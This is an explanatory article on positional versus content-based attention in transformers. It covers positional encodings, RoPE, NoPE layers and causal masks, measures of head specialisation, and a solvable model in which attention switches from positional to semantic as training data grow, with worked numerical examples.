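# Positional shortcuts and semantic representations in small and large language models, and the evidence for a shift between them

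## How a transformer represents words and their order

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of text and predicts a missing or following piece of it. Nearly all of today's large language models are transformers. A transformer can relate the words in a sentence by their position or by their meaning. A widely repeated claim is that models with little training data or few parameters (the adjustable numbers inside them) rely on position, while models with more rely on meaning. The claim goes back to Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024), who derived such a switch for a single simplified layer as its training data grow, in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*.

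### From text to vectors

A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In the examples below, every word is one token. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, with a shared English and German vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that the network learns during training. The word "dog" has the same embedding wherever it appears in a sentence.

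The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, six in the encoder of the original design and 96 in GPT-3. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. Each part adds its output to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream, which is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. After a few layers, the vector at "dog" can hold traces of the neighbouring words and of the position of "dog", as well as the identity of the word. This makes "content" hard to define deep inside a network.

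The claim speaks of "more", and that can mean more of several things. Results about one of these quantities need not hold for another.

- Parameters: all the numbers that training adjusts, embeddings included. Their count is what people usually mean by the size of a model.
- Embedding dimension: the length d of each token's vector, 512 in the base model of Vaswani and colleagues.
- Training examples: the n pieces of text, or pairs of input and correct answer, from which the model learns.
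- Training steps: the successive small adjustments to the parameters. Each step uses a batch of examples, and a long run can go through the same examples many times.
- Training loss: the model's average error on the training examples, which the adjustments are meant to reduce.
- Test error: the model's average error on examples that it did not meet in training.

### Attention

Attention works in units called heads, which run side by side in each layer. A head multiplies the vector of each token by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value. The score between token i and token j is the dot product of the query of i with the key of j, divided by the square root of their length dₖ:

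sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √dₖ

A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

The output at token i is the weighted sum of the values. With all queries, keys and values stacked into the matrices Q, K and V, the outputs for all tokens are softmax(QKᵀ/√dₖ)V. When the weight aᵢⱼ is large, researchers say that token i "attends to" token j. Dividing by √dₖ keeps long vectors from producing huge scores, which would push nearly all the weight onto one token and slow down learning. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads per layer, each with queries and keys of length 64, so that different heads could pick up different relations.

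These formulas do not depend on a token's position. If the input tokens are shuffled, their queries, keys and values move with them, so the table of scores contains the same numbers with its rows and columns rearranged. Softmax divides by a sum over each row, and the output for each token is a weighted sum of the values. Neither sum depends on the order of its terms, so each token gets the same vector as it would without the shuffle. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives this proof in matrix form and calls the property permutation equivariance, meaning that rearranging the input rearranges the output in the same way and changes nothing else.

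The feed-forward network treats every token separately, so the property holds through any number of layers. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" give the same three vectors, a bag of words from which no later computation can recover who bit whom. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (Cirrincione, 2026) states the theorem too broadly, for any transformer without a positional signal. The proof requires every token to be able to attend to every other, which most language models do not allow.

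Removing positional information makes a transformer much worse at filling in hidden words when attention runs in both directions. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained such models with and without it in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words left to choose from, was about 4 with positional information and 147 without it.

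### Adding a vector for each position

The original transformer represents word order with positional encodings. Vaswani and colleagues gave each position its own vector, the same length as a token embedding, and added it to the embedding of the token at that position. They computed these vectors from sines and cosines of different wavelengths, and found that vectors learned in training worked almost equally well.

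Addition has a useful consequence. Write x for the embedding, p for the position vector and M for the product of the head's query and key matrices. Leaving out the scaling, the score that Cirrincione writes down multiplies out into four terms:

(xᵢ + pᵢ) M (xⱼ + pⱼ)ᵀ = xᵢMxⱼᵀ + xᵢMpⱼᵀ + pᵢMxⱼᵀ + pᵢMpⱼᵀ

The term xᵢMxⱼᵀ depends only on the identities of the two tokens, and pᵢMpⱼᵀ depends only on their positions. The other two terms, xᵢMpⱼᵀ and pᵢMxⱼᵀ, combine the identity of one token with the position of the other. Training determines M, and therefore how much each term contributes to the attention score.

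A small calculation shows the difference between the two pure terms. Take "dog bites man", let M be the identity, so that a score is a plain dot product, and leave out the scaling. Give the words these content vectors:

dog = (2, 1), bites = (1, 0), man = (0, 1)

The scores from "bites" are 2 for "dog", 1 for "bites" itself and 0 for "man". Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

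The same three vectors can instead represent places, regardless of the words in them: (2, 1) for place 1, (1, 0) for place 2 and (0, 1) for place 3. "Bites" is in place 2, so the arithmetic and the weights are the same as before. The next step is to swap "dog" and "man".

| Scores computed from | Sentence | Weight on place 1 | Weight on place 2 | Weight on place 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content vectors | dog bites man | 0.67 (dog) | 0.24 (bites) | 0.09 (man) |
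| Content vectors | man bites dog | 0.09 (man) | 0.24 (bites) | 0.67 (dog) |
| Position vectors | dog bites man | 0.67 (dog) | 0.24 (bites) | 0.09 (man) |
| Position vectors | man bites dog | 0.67 (man) | 0.24 (bites) | 0.09 (dog) |

In "man bites dog", the head that uses content vectors still puts its large weight on "dog", now at the end of the sentence, while the head that uses position vectors keeps it on place 1, which now holds "man". The swapped sentence is needed to tell the two heads apart because their weights are the same at every place in "dog bites man".

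When both heads use the content vectors as values, only the head with position-based weights captures the difference in meaning between the two sentences. Its output at "bites" is (1.58, 0.76) for "dog bites man" and (0.42, 0.76) for "man bites dog". The head with content-based weights produces (1.58, 0.76) at "bites" for both sentences, so its output does not show who did the biting.

### Rotary encoding

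Most recent models use rotary positional encoding, or RoPE, which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) proposed in *RoFormer*. RoPE rotates every query and key in each head by an angle proportional to the token's position, just before the dot product, and adds no position vectors to the residual stream.

Two dimensions are enough to see how this works. Let the angle be 30 degrees per place, and take a query and a key of length 1 that point the same way before rotation. If they belong to places 1 and 3, RoPE turns one by 30 degrees and the other by 90. They end up 60 degrees apart, and their dot product is cos 60° = 0.5. At places 11 and 13 the angles are 330 and 390 degrees, again 60 apart, and the score is again 0.5. In general, with R(m) for the rotation at position m,

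(R(m)q) · (R(n)k) = qᵀR(n − m)k

so the score depends on the two positions only through the distance between them. Real heads have many more dimensions. RoPE splits them into pairs and turns each pair at its own speed, some fast and some very slowly.

The RoPE formula still contains the query and the key, so the score combines content and distance in one product and does not split into four terms. But a head can become almost purely positional if its queries and keys barely differ across tokens, because its scores then vary almost entirely with distance.

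### The causal mask, and layers with no encoding

Models that generate text from left to right, such as the GPT models, also use a causal mask. During training the whole text is present at once, so without the mask a model could attend to the next word instead of having to predict it. The mask sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero, so each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it.

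The mask breaks the symmetry between word orders, as *Transformer Dissection* (2019) proved. How much order a model can recover this way depends on its depth. *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?* (Irie, 2025) explains why with pairs of shuffled sequences, and the same argument applies to "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" if a full stop follows each. With a single layer and no positional encoding, the full stop attends to the same words with the same weights in both sentences, so its output is the same. With two layers, its output differs because "bites" can attend only to itself and the word before it in the first layer. Using the content vectors from above, the first-layer output for "bites" is (1.73, 0.73) after "dog" and (0.73, 0.27) after "man". The full stop in the second layer then attends to different vectors in the two sentences, which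 lets the model use word order.

Researchers call a layer without positional encoding a NoPE layer. In *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) proved that, with suitable parameters, the first layer of a masked NoPE model can compute every token's absolute position, and later layers can use this to compute relative distances. For example, the first layer can do this with a head that spreads its attention evenly over all tokens up to the current one. If the marker at the start of the text has a value of 1 and every other token has a value of 0, the head outputs 1 at the first position, 1/2 at the second, 1/3 at the third and so on.

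Haviv and colleagues have good evidence that training finds something similar to such parameters, which their existence alone does not guarantee. They trained left-to-right models of up to 1.3 billion parameters without positional encoding. At the largest size, the perplexity was 13.10, against 13.05 with learned position vectors and 12.51 with ALiBi, a method that lowers a token's score more the further back it is. A probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal vectors, could estimate a token's position from the middle layers about as well as in the model with learned position vectors. Shuffling the words before a token raised the average loss on that token from about 4 to about 11, which shows that the model was using their order.

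In the same experiments, the gap to ALiBi shrank from 2.21 points of perplexity at 125 million parameters to 0.59 at 1.3 billion. This may only mean that larger models are better at inferring position on their own, so it isn't clear evidence that they need position less.

The mask also introduces traces of absolute position into RoPE models, although RoPE itself encodes only the distance between tokens. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, found these traces in the attention of Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. Part of the reason is that the softmax denominator has one term for the first token, two for the second and a hundred for the hundredth, so the same score yields a different weight at different positions. When the researchers removed the mask, the traces fell to between 9% and 35% of their former strength. What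 remained came through the residual stream, largely from the first token, which can attend only to itself. The effect is concentrated in roughly the first 25 tokens.

Model builders now combine these methods. *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) lists Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 among the models that use RoPE in every layer, while Command R7B and SmolLM3 use NoPE in one layer out of four. Kimi K3 also uses NoPE in the layers that attend to the whole text. In many of these mixed designs, the other layers are local. In Command R7B, for example, a token in those layers attends only to a fixed number of the most recent tokens (a sliding window).

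Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* how the local layers can supply the NoPE layers with information about position. With a window of 64 tokens and roughly even weights, the outputs at two neighbouring tokens share 63 of the 64 terms they average, those at tokens two places apart share 62, and so on until the windows no longer overlap. Closer tokens therefore have more similar vectors, which a NoPE layer further up can use to pick out nearby tokens. Without a window, the signal fades in long texts. Around position 1,000, two tokens ten places apart share 99% of their terms, so their vectors are nearly identical. In hybrid models of 120 and 350 million parameters, Dawes and colleagues found this preference for recent tokens before any training, and it grew stronger as training went on.

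## Positional attention, content-based attention and shortcuts

Swapping "dog" and "man" showed which of two heads followed words and which followed positions. In *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) used swaps like this to define positional and symbolic attention in general, and then to measure both in the heads of real language models.

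### The definitions

The definitions apply to one head, on one input, for one querying token at a fixed position. L(x, j) is the attention score that the querying token gives to a token with vector x at position j, where j and k are any two positions other than the querying token's.

- A head acts positionally if L(xₖ, j) = L(xⱼ, j). Putting a different token at position j leaves the score of that position unchanged.
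- A head acts by content if L(xⱼ, k) = L(xⱼ, j). A token keeps its score when it moves to another position. Urrutia and colleagues call this "symbolic", and other papers call it "semantic".

Even a positional head's attention weights can depend on the identity of the querying token. In Urrutia and colleagues' index task, the input is a row of symbols followed by a number, and the model has to output the symbol at the position given by that number. The head must use the number to find the right position, but it still acts positionally because the symbols in the row don't affect its attention weights.

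Under these definitions, a head without positional encoding (NoPE) always counts as content-based, because its score formula contains no position. This label can mislead, since a NoPE head in a later layer can still use positional information in the token vectors. Rerunning the model on a rearranged prompt exposes such a head, because the earlier layers then add each position's information to whichever token is now there.

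A head can meet both conditions at once only if it gives every token the same score. The score of position j is L(xⱼ, j). If the head acts positionally, this equals L(xₖ, j), and if it also acts by content, that equals L(xₖ, k), which is the score of position k. Urrutia and colleagues call this the exclusion principle and prove a version for heads that meet the conditions only roughly. Let D₁ be the average squared change in a position's score when the tokens change places at random, and D₂ the average squared change in a token's score. Then

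variance of the scores ≤ D₁ + D₂

A head for which both D₁ and D₂ are small therefore spreads its attention almost evenly. For example, if a content-based head gives the three words before a full stop the scores 2, 1 and 0, the variance is 2/3, D₂ is 0 and D₁ is 4/3, so the inequality holds by a wide margin.

### Measuring the heads of real models

Trained heads rarely meet either condition exactly, so Urrutia and colleagues measure how close they come. They divide a prompt into blocks and average the head's weights within each block. Then they swap blocks i and j and average again. Let v = (dᵢ, dⱼ) be the two averages before the swap, v′ the averages at the same two places afterwards, and u = (dⱼ, dᵢ) the original pair in reverse order. The two measures are

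positional score = Σ α cos(v′, v)

content score = Σ α cos(v′, u)

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. The sums run over all the swaps, and the factors α add up to 1 and are larger for swaps between blocks with very different weights.

If the averages are 0.6 and 0.1 and do not change after the swap, the positional score for that swap is 1 and the content score is 0.32. If the averages trade places, the positional score is 0.32 and the content score is 1. With averages of 0.3 and 0.2, the lower score is still 0.92 in either case. A high positional score is therefore weak evidence of positional attention unless the content score is low. The cosine also ignores the overall size of the averages, so a head that puts 1% of its attention on the two blocks can score as high as one that puts all of it there.

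Urrutia and colleagues applied the scores to prompts with 256 lines such as "Alice likes the color Red", followed by a question about which colour one person likes. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model with 26 layers of eight heads, the early layers had high positional scores and the late layers tended towards high content scores. Heads that scored high on one measure scored low on the other, as the exclusion principle predicts for uneven attention.

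They ran the same analysis on four Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2 models. A follow-up by Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026), *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, describes positional attention in earlier layers and content-based attention in deeper ones as common to many real models. The evidence comes from a single kind of prompt and from models of about three billion parameters or fewer. It compares layers within trained models, so it does not show that a model shifts from positional to content-based attention as it trains or grows. At the start of training, both scores are high because random initial weights spread attention almost evenly.

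### Two ways to count letters

The same network can solve one task equally well with either kind of attention. Cui and colleagues demonstrated this in an appendix to their paper on the phase transition, using the histogram task. In this task, the model replaces each letter in a sequence with the number of times that letter occurs, so A B B C A B becomes 2 3 3 1 2 3. The network had one attention layer and a small feed-forward network, with a learned vector for each letter and for each position. They trained it on 35,000 sequences and tested it on 15,000. Each sequence had 15 letters drawn at random from an alphabet of 15.

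In the positional solution, the attention weights are almost the same for every sequence. Each position puts its largest weight on itself and spreads the rest about evenly over the others. The output is a mix of all the letters in the sequence, with extra weight on the letter at that position, and the feed-forward network computes the count from this mix. In the content-based solution, identical letters attend more strongly to each other regardless of their positions.

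Cui and colleagues obtained the two solutions by fixing some of the weights at zero and training the rest. They split every vector into two halves, one for the letter and one for the position. Zeros in the query and key matrices removed the letter half from the attention scores for the positional solution, and the position half for the content-based solution. Over ten runs, average test accuracy was 99.885% for the positional solution and 99.895% for the content-based one.

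To test whether such a solution would last once the weights could change, Cui and colleagues unfroze them, added a little random noise and trained for another 100 passes through the data. The old and new weights, treated as two long vectors, were 0.61 apart for the positional solution and 0.46 apart for the content-based one, whereas the first round of training had moved them by about 159 and 164. Accuracy rose slightly and the attention patterns stayed the same.

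Both solutions are therefore at least close to local minima of the training loss, where any small change to the weights increases the loss. The experiment does not show which solution a network would reach from an ordinary random start, because the frozen zeros determined the solution in advance.

The positional solution is also a borderline case under the definitions of Urrutia and colleagues. Its attention head would get both a high positional score and a high content score, because the definitions leave the querying token out of the comparison and the remaining weights are nearly even. Cui and colleagues call the solution positional because the head's weights hardly change from one sequence to the next.

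### Word order, meaning and shortcuts

Positional attention does not always make a model sensitive to word order. With the content vectors from the earlier example, a head that gives each word a weight of 1/3 outputs (1, 0.67) for both "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". A positional head keeps information about order only if it weights some positions more than others. The histogram task does not require information about order, because shuffling a sequence leaves its letter counts unchanged.

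Content-based attention may have nothing to do with meaning. In the histogram task, it only matches identical letters, which have no meaning. Similarly, induction heads in language models help the model predict B when a text contains A B and later A again.

Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, measured how strongly rotary encoding can affect a head, without running the model on any text. Let G be the product of the head's query and key matrices, and P(Δ) the change that the rotation makes to this product at a distance of Δ tokens. With ‖·‖² for the sum of the squared entries of a matrix, the measure is

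ρ = average of ‖P(Δ)‖² / ‖G‖² over the distances 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on

If ρ is 0, rotary encoding makes no difference to the head's scores at any of these distances, for any input. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, heads with lower ρ tended to be stronger induction heads, with rank correlations between −0.55 and −0.74. The ten strongest induction heads in each model were all in the lowest 7% to 30% of heads by ρ, depending on the model.

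Bento identified the induction heads with repeated sequences of random tokens, so these heads can match tokens even in text that makes no sense. Their matching is content-based, but it depends indirectly on position. In the mechanism that Elhage and colleagues described, an earlier head uses position to copy the identity of the preceding token into each token's vector, and the induction head then searches for a match.

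A meaning-based representation has to meet a stricter test. It should be similar for "the dog bites the man" and "the man is bitten by the dog", but different for "the man bites the dog". A content-based head can fail this test where a positional head does better, as with the outputs at "bites" in the earlier example.

Whether a rule is a shortcut depends on the task. If the instruction is to name the third word, using position is the correct method. Using position is a shortcut when it only correlates with the right answer in the training data. A model trained only on active sentences could learn that the first noun is the doer, a word-order heuristic that fails on "the man is bitten by the dog". Content can supply shortcuts too. A model that classifies a review as favourable because it contains "good" will misjudge "not good".

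With only one kind of attention, a single head in a single layer cannot solve every task. Urrutia and colleagues proved that a purely content-based head cannot solve the index task, which asks for the symbol at a given position. Rearranging the symbols changes which one is at that position but leaves the head's output unchanged. In a retrieval task, the model receives a list of pairs, such as a letter and a number, and must find the pair with a given letter. They proved that a purely positional head cannot do this unless further processing follows the attention. If the letter occurs more than once and the model must return its last occurrence, the head needs content to find the letter and position to choose between the matches.

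### Hard cases

A head that always attends to the previous token is positional, because it attends there whatever the token is. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, found such a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B and showed how rotary encoding can produce one. Before rotation, all the keys point the same way and the query is offset by one rotation step, so it lines up exactly with the key one place back. The fastest pair of dimensions turns by one radian per token. With vectors of length 1, the previous token then scores 1, and its two neighbours score cos 1 = 0.54. The next-highest score within the last ten tokens is 0.96, for the token seven places back, because it is six steps from the previous token and six radians is almost a full circle. Longer vectors widen all these gaps, so the attention can be made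 as sharp as necessary.

The head passes on the identity of the previous word, so "positional" describes how it chooses a token, not the information it moves.

A head in which each token attends to itself is harder to classify, because it could be selecting the token by position or by matching content. Barbero and colleagues found such a head in the last layer of Gemma 7B and count it as positional. In a follow-up to that work, Urrutia and colleagues point out that either mechanism can carry a token's own information forward. The small models they trained used the content-based one.

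Now take a head that attends from a verb to its subject. In "The dog near the cat slept", its weight at "slept" falls on "dog", and so would the weight of a head that looks four places back or of one that looks for the word "dog". Two more sentences separate them:

| Sentence | Looks four places back | Looks for "dog" | Looks for the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dog near the cat slept | dog | dog | dog |
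| The cat near the dog slept | cat | dog | cat |
| Near the cat the dog slept | the | dog | dog |

The subject head relies on grammatical structure, which earlier layers must have computed from words and order together, so it fits neither definition. Swapping the two nouns makes the head look positional, because the subject role stays at the same position. A test that only swaps single words could therefore easily classify it as a positional head. Moving whole phrases makes it look content-based, because the attention weight then follows "dog".

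Barbero and colleagues also describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and otherwise to the token at the start of the text. If an apostrophe just before the querying token trades places with an earlier word, the attention weight moves to the start token rather than staying on the same position or following the apostrophe. On text without apostrophes, the head always attends to the start token, so its pattern would not suggest that it responds to content.

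The prompt can shift the behaviour of a whole model in this way. When Urrutia and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B about the first line of the list, content-based behaviour dominated. As they asked about lines closer to the end, the positional scores rose and the content scores fell, although only the location of the answer had changed. The term "positional head" therefore describes how a head behaves on the prompts tested. Bento's ρ doesn't depend on prompts, but it measures only how much a head could respond to rotary encoding, so a head with a high ρ may still ignore position on a given text.

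### What an attention pattern can show

If a token's attention weight is zero, its value does not enter that head's output. A single attention pattern can establish little more than this, and the model may still get the same information from another token's vector if an earlier layer copied it there. A large weight shows where a head could be getting information, but not whether later layers use it. Barbero and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about whether high attention scores reflect a meaningful preference.

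The histogram task, in which a model counts how often each letter occurs in a sequence, shows how an attention pattern can mislead. In *Counting in Small Transformers*, Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024) trained several one-layer models without positional encodings on sequences of ten letters from an alphabet of 32. They distinguish two ways to count. In relation-based counting, attention compares the letters and passes a single quantity to the feed-forward network, which then needs only one hidden unit. In inventory-based counting, attention only mixes the letters together, and the feed-forward network needs a hidden unit for each of the 32 letters.

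One of the models used standard softmax attention and had visibly larger weights between identical letters, resembling relation-based counting. It needed at least 32 hidden units to come close to perfect accuracy because softmax makes the weights at each position add up to 1. Any component that all the letters share therefore leaves the attention layer at the same strength whatever the count. Without a common signal for the count, the feed-forward network has to check each letter of the alphabet separately.

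Another model learned attention weights that did not depend on the input, with about 0.16 on a token's own position and 0.09 on each other position. It reached 100% accuracy with 64 hidden units. The two models have very different attention patterns, but the feed-forward network stores the whole alphabet in both.

Adding a special token at the start of the sequence made relation-based counting possible with softmax. The weight on this token depends on how many of the letters match, and the feed-forward network can compute the count from it. In the trained model that Behrens and colleagues examined, identical letters attended to each other less than different letters did. The comparison works equally well when matches get lower weights, so even in a content-based head, a large weight does not necessarily indicate a match.

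Urrutia and colleagues give a more artificial example for the retrieval task. Their purely positional head puts weights of 0.67 and 0.09 on two letter-number pairs and 0.24 on the querying letter, whatever the tokens are. The feed-forward network can still identify each token in the resulting blend and return the pair whose letter matches, so the layer as a whole finds an item by its content even though its attention ignores content.

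Stronger evidence comes from changing something inside a model and seeing how this affects its answers. Urrutia and colleagues trained models with one layer, one head and a single rotation speed, which they varied between models. Models with slow rotation did badly on the index task, because a slowly rotating pair of dimensions carries little information about distance. Models with fast rotation did badly on retrieval, because the rotation disturbed the match between letters. No model with one speed could solve the task of finding the last occurrence, but a model with two speeds, one of them zero, could. In trained models, researchers can use activation patching, which copies internal activity from a run on one prompt into a run on another to see whether the answer changes.

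## A solvable model that switches from position to content as data grow

The letter-counting experiment found a positional and a content-based solution to one task, but it did not show which one the training data favour. Cui and colleagues answered that question for a simpler attention layer, where they could calculate the training loss of each solution. The positional solution has the lower loss until the number of training examples passes a certain threshold, after which the content-based solution does. They presented the result at NeurIPS in 2024 and published a journal version in July 2025.

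Cui and colleagues were motivated by a dispute about whether the abrupt gains in ability that language models sometimes seem to show are fast but smooth improvements or sharp boundaries between two ways of solving a task. Physicists call such a sharp boundary a phase transition. A magnet, for example, loses its magnetisation at a critical temperature. The boundary is perfectly sharp only in the limit of infinitely many particles, so Cui and colleagues built a model of attention with a similar limit, in which the embedding dimension and the number of training examples both go to infinity.

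### The data and the target

A fixed formula, the target or "teacher", produces the correct output for every input. An attention layer, the "student", is trained to reproduce these outputs. Because Cui and colleagues chose the target, they can compare the student's weights with the target after training.

Each input is an artificial sentence x, a table with one row for each token and d columns. In the case worked out in detail, a sentence has two tokens, and every entry is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 0.25. There is no vocabulary or grammar, and neither token carries information about the other.

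The target adds two attention matrices and applies the sum to the tokens:

y(x) = [(1 − ω) softmax(xQ⋆Q⋆ᵀxᵀ / d) + ωA] x

Q⋆ is a vector of d random numbers that stays the same for all sentences. The content term depends on a token only through its component in the direction of Q⋆. The matrix A is constant and ignores the tokens. The number ω, between 0 and 1, sets the mixture: at ω = 0 the target is purely content-based, and at ω = 1 it is purely positional. The detailed case has ω = 0.3 and

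A = ((0.6, 0.4), (0.4, 0.6))

so the positional part gives each token a weight of 0.6 on itself and 0.4 on the other token.

A two-token sentence shows how the target works. Let hᵢ = xᵢ · Q⋆ / √d be the component of token i in the content direction, which has a standard deviation of about 0.5 across random tokens. The content score between tokens i and j is hᵢhⱼ. Suppose h₁ = 1 and h₂ = −0.5. Token 1 has a score of 1 with itself and −0.5 with token 2. The exponentials of these scores are 2.72 and 0.61, which normalize to weights of 0.82 and 0.18. Token 2 has a score of −0.5 with token 1 and 0.25 with itself, which gives weights of 0.32 and 0.68. The target multiplies these weights by 0.7 and adds 0.3 times A.

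| Attention matrix | Token 1 on itself | Token 1 on token 2 | Token 2 on token 1 | Token 2 on itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content term | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| A | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Target (ω = 0.3) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

The correct output is therefore 0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ for token 1 and 0.34x₁ + 0.66x₂ for token 2. The weights depend on the sentence. If h₁ and h₂ are both 0.5, all the content scores are equal, and the target output for each token gives a weight of 0.53 to that token and 0.47 to the other.

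This A does not encode word order. Swapping the two tokens swaps A's two rows and its two columns, which leaves the matrix unchanged. The content term follows the tokens, so the swap only exchanges the two outputs. A student could therefore solve this task without knowing which token came first. In an appendix, Cui and colleagues repeat the experiment with A = ((0.3, 0.7), (0.8, 0.2)), which does distinguish the two positions. They find the same overall behavior, but the transition occurs at different values.

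### The student and its training data

The student is a single attention layer:

f(x) = softmax((x + p)QQᵀ(x + p)ᵀ / d)(x + p)

Training changes only Q, a vector of d numbers. Queries and keys share this vector (the weights are "tied"), and each token's query is a single number. The values are the input vectors themselves, and no feed-forward network follows. The rows of p are fixed positional vectors. The first, p₁, has the same number in every entry, and the second is −p₁. The target contains no positional vectors, so the student can use p only to imitate the effect of A.

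Because each query is one number, the score between tokens i and j is a product zᵢzⱼ. With p₁ scaled to length 1,

z₁ = x₁ · Q / √d + m

z₂ = x₂ · Q / √d − m

where m = p₁ · Q / √d. The first term in each line comes from the token and the second from its place. A token has a length of about 16 when d is 1,000, far longer than p₁, but its component in any one fixed direction is typically only about 0.5. The short positional vector can therefore affect the scores as much as the tokens do.

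The loss is the squared difference between the student's output and the target's, divided by 2d and summed over the n training sentences, plus a penalty of λ‖Q‖²/2 that discourages large weights. Q̂ is the vector that minimizes this loss. The student can match the target exactly only when ω = 0, with Q̂ = Q⋆, because otherwise its single softmax must approximate a sum of two matrices.

Cui and colleagues measure the amount of data by the ratio α = n/d, which they call the sample complexity. (Elsewhere in learning theory, the term usually means the number of examples a task requires.) When d = 1,000, α = 0.5 corresponds to 500 sentences and α = 2 to 2,000. In the theory, n and d go to infinity while α and the sentence length stay fixed.

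Counting the unknowns suggests why n must grow in proportion to d. To use content, the student must estimate the d numbers that give the direction of Q⋆. Each training sentence provides two numbers about that direction, one for each row of the target's attention matrix, because the weights in a row add up to 1. The student already has the direction p₁ it needs to use position, so it only has to find a suitable strength m, which a few sentences can determine. Doubling d without adding sentences halves α, so in this model a larger embedding dimension alone favours the positional solution.

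### Overlaps and the two solutions

Two numbers describe what the trained weights have picked up. The overlap m, already defined, measures how far Q̂ points along the positional vector. The overlap θ measures how far it points along the content direction:

θ = Q̂ᵀΣQ⋆ / d

Σ is the covariance matrix of the tokens. In the case worked out in detail, each entry of a token has variance 0.25, so θ is 0.25 Q̂ · Q⋆ / d. If Q̂ equals Q⋆, θ is about 0.25. If Q̂ is an unrelated random vector of the same length, θ is typically around 0.01 at d = 1,000 and shrinks towards zero as d grows.

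Cui and colleagues found two solutions that matter.

In the positional solution, θ = 0 and m > 0. Without the tokens' content, z₁ would be m and z₂ would be −m, so each token would have a score of m² with itself and −m² with the other. With m = 0.375, this would give weights of 0.57 and 0.43 in every sentence, which is the average of the target's weights over all sentences. But the vector that responds to p₁ also responds to each token's component in that direction. This adds random amounts to z₁ and z₂ that are unrelated to the target and have a standard deviation of at least half of m. Cui and colleagues therefore describe the mechanism as partly positional.

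In the content-based solution, m = 0 and θ > 0. The positional vectors no longer affect the scores, and how closely z₁ and z₂ follow the target's h₁ and h₂ depends on how well Q̂ aligns with Q⋆. With Q̂ = Q⋆, the student would assign the weights 0.82, 0.18, 0.32 and 0.68 to the sample sentence, where the target has 0.75, 0.25, 0.34 and 0.66. It exaggerates the differences between tokens because it leaves out A, but it favors the same tokens as the target.

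The equations may have further solutions, and Cui and colleagues report only that they found none with a lower training loss than these two.

### How the calculation works

A direct formula for Q̂ would have to handle d weights and n sentences at once, so the calculation replaces them with a few averages. Besides m and θ, these include the typical size of the token-dependent part of z₁ and z₂, and a measure of how easily the fit to one sentence can shift them. As n and d grow, the averages stop depending on which random sentences are in the training set.

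One half of the equations takes a single typical training sentence and solves a minimisation over two numbers, z₁ and z₂. The solution balances a good fit to that sentence against closeness to the values that the rest of the training set implies. The difference between the solution and those implied values acts as a pull on the weights. The equations average this pull over all possible sentences and multiply it by α, because the total pull grows with the number of training sentences. The other half balances the total pull against the penalty λ and returns new values for m, θ and the other averages. Cui and colleagues repeat the two steps numerically until the values stop changing, which is why they call the equations self-consistent. Separate formulas then convert the final values into a training loss and a test error.

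The equations describe how averages in an algorithm called generalised approximate message passing (GAMP) change from one step to the next. Cui and colleagues connect them to training by showing that the training loss has zero slope at GAMP's fixed points. A solution of the equations can therefore be a local minimum or a saddle point of the loss, as well as the global minimum, which is how the same equations yield both the positional and the content-based solution. Cui and colleagues also derived the equations by the replica method, a heuristic technique that physicists developed for disordered magnets.

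### The threshold between the solutions

For a sizeable range of ω, though not every value, Cui and colleagues found a threshold α_c at which the positional and content-based solutions have equal training losses. As α rises past α_c, the lowest-loss solution that they found switches from positional to content-based. With ω = 0.3, α_c is below 2, so the switch happens at fewer than 2,000 sentences when d is 1,000.

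The losses of the two solutions change gradually with α and cross. At the crossing, the best solution switches from one to the other, so its overlap m drops to zero and its overlap θ jumps from zero to a positive value. Both solutions still exist on either side of the crossing, so a student already in the positional minimum has no gradient to follow out of it when the other minimum becomes lower.

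To test the crossing, Cui and colleagues ran gradient descent twice at each value of α, starting once from p₁ and once from Q⋆. They used d = 1,000, went through the data 5,000 times and averaged over 24 random versions of the problem. The difference between the two final training losses agreed well with the theory over the range of α they tried.

Their measurements of the overlaps are weaker evidence for a switch. In these measurements, θ also replaces m at α_c, but the jump comes from starting gradient descent at p₁ below the threshold and at Q⋆ above it. The measurements do confirm that the two solutions exist and have the predicted overlaps.

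The theory assumes infinite n and d, so Cui and colleagues also checked how quickly finite models approach its predictions. They kept α at 1.5 and increased d from 10 to 500, with 30 runs at each size. As d grew, the values of m and θ clustered more tightly around two separate points, one for each solution.

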